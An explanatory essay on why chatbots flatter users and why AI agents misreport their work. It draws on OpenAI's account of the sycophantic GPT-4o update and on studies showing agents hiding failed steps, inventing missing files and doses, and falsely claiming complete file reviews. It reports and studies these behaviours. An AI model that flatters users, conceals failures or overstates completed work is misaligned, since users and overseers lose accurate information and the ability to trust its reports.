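A chatbot often has bad news for its user, for example that a business plan has a serious flaw or that the program it just wrote doesn't work. Unlike a contractor, it has no contract to protect, but its maker trains it partly on what users like, and users often like good news. It can therefore learn sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, even if no one at the company decides to withhold anything.

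### From ratings to flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT:

1. It starts with a general language model and trains it on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes answers to new prompts.
3. Several reward signals score each answer. Some measure whether it is correct or safe, and others whether users like it.
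4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The company tests the result, partly on a small group of users, and decides whether to release it.

User approval counts in the third and fifth steps, and its weight can decide which answers training favours. In an invented example, a user asks about a flawed business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the company's main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. If approval makes up 10 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 7.2. At 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 7.1, and training will favour flattery from then on.

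The result resembles Prendergast's yes-men, but they adjust their reports on purpose, whereas training simply reinforces whatever scored well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

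The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't report a test that isolated their effect.

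OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release process did not test for it specifically. Before OpenAI released an update to the model, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. However, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

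The testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the figures were favourable. Thiokol's engineers had a similar problem when they could not quantify the danger of cold O-rings. The user trial was also badly suited to catching the fault, because OpenAI's trials measure approval, partly through the same thumbs ratings that it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in them.

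Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result. The company instructs its models, in published guidelines, not to be sycophantic, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model with such "different goals than they want for it". But managers chose to trust the approval figures over their own testers.

OpenAI said in its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second post, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception block a release even when user trials looked good. Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of customer approval, but flattery should score worse on it than on short-term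 feedback, since some users will have found out by then that the business plan they were praised for was bad.

### Whether users prefer the flattering version

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models on personal questions. The models, listed in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven that anyone can download. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so companies have since replaced many of these models.

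On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The main figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, and typically under a third of the answers to requests for general advice did so. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

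The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's answer. The table shows the effect of the flattering version on people's average ratings in the live chats and in one of the imagined disputes.

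| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The last row suggests that flattery can raise revenue, because a chatbot that people want to use again keeps its subscribers and earns more from customers who pay by use. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy. But the 13 percent is a change in an average rating on a seven-point scale, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back or paid.

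The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot condemned the user's behaviour. People may have been avoiding a scolding as much as seeking praise. A tactful but honest chatbot might have done as well as the flattering one, but the experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval.

In the third experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't make the flattery less effective. Participants also often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest, and users who don't recognise flattery won't stop using a chatbot because of it.

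### Agents that hide failed steps

An agent reports on its own work, so its position is closer to a contractor's. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models, using 200 tasks that each had a problem, such as a broken tool. The instructions did not pressure the agents to hide the problem. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer disclosed it.

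| What had gone wrong | What the agent left out | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | That it could not read the file | 63% |
| The file did not contain the answer | That the information was missing | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | That it had used the other file | 54% |
| The agent had no download tool | That the download had failed | 72% |
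| The file to download did not exist | That the download had failed | 61% |

In the last two situations, agents also invented the missing file and saved it under the requested name in 22 and 45 percent of cases, respectively. The researchers counted an invented file as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic.

Ignorance doesn't explain all of these answers. While looking up a drug, one agent logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose in its answer. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition covers any final report that makes the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

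The wording of the task made a large difference. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a failure. When the researchers removed the fixed format for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the same three models still misreported in 25 to 50 percent of cases. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses from six models after an action had failed. Agents that had to follow a structured rule for reporting evidence made far fewer false claims of success, and most of their answers remained useful.

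### Whether newer models do better

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they could finish, unlike the experiments above, whose agents couldn't complete their tasks as instructed. They asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to say how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to handle at once. The researchers compared each final report with the automatic record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

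Agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely reported that it had read every file, and in another 28 percent it didn't mention that it had missed any. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Share of those that were misleading |
|---|---|---|
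| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 96% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 80% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest of the files.

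The test covers only five kinds of review. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to everyday tasks. They developed the test mainly on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against it, yet Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate.

These studies used different tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell whether misreporting has become less common since 2025. The companies' own results on related measures have improved. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that earlier models often invented the output of tools they didn't have, whereas Claude Mythos Preview identified the tool as missing. The share of false-premise questions handled honestly rose from 76 to 80 percent.

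The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate of hallucinations, or invented facts, fell from 12.2 percent to 4.2 percent with GPT-6 Astra, which Smyth and colleagues did not test. OpenAI also gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and found that Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards. This tests whether a model stays within its limits, but a model that stays within them can still misreport its work. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests in September, which makes its results harder to compare over time.

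### Customer approval or flawed scoring

Agents may misreport their work because of how they were trained, which has little to do with customers. If a grader sees only the final report during training, an agent that falsely claims success can score as well as one that achieved it. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent has finished.

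The evidence so far suggests that the two problems have different main causes. User ratings played a documented part in GPT-4o's flattery. Flawed scoring better explains the behaviour of the agents in the file reviews, which had no user's opinion to agree with and so weren't flattering anyone in the usual sense. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy to finish that the agents always did what they reported and never learned to report a failure. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation of the agents' behaviour.

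A company could train three copies of one model to test whether AI products soften bad news because they are rewarded for users' approval or because graders check their work poorly. It could reward the first copy based on user ratings, the second based on scores from graders who read only the final report, and the third based on scores from graders who also check the record of the agent's actions. If the first copy flattered users most but only the third reported its failures, the two causes would be separate.

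The two may reinforce each other. Like the careless grader, a customer who reads only the final report will probably prefer the agent that claims to have finished. Misreporting would then pass a trial with users, just as flattery passed OpenAI's trial.

Business buyers might behave differently from people discussing a quarrel. A company that asks an agent to check its payments software loses money if the agent misses a fault, so it has good reason to pay for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues studied members of the public, so we can't infer from their results what such a buyer would choose. But a buyer can reward accuracy only if it can tell whether the agent was accurate. If it never looks at the record of the agent's actions, it may learn that the agent didn't read a file only when the software fails.

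AI companies also now test and train their models against these faults. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 for honesty and sycophancy, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". After the trouble with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This may have helped in similar situations. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when Guo and colleagues asked it to download a file that didn't exist, which they attribute to OpenAI's work against deception. But when a broken tool kept it from reading a file, it hid the failure 63 percent of the time.

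The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews. They might have done even worse without the training, but nobody has published the same test on a version that didn't receive it. A buyer still can't assume that a fix for impossible tasks also works for tedious ones. It could use a method from the Gujarat pollution trial and check a random sample of agents' reports against the record of what the agents did.
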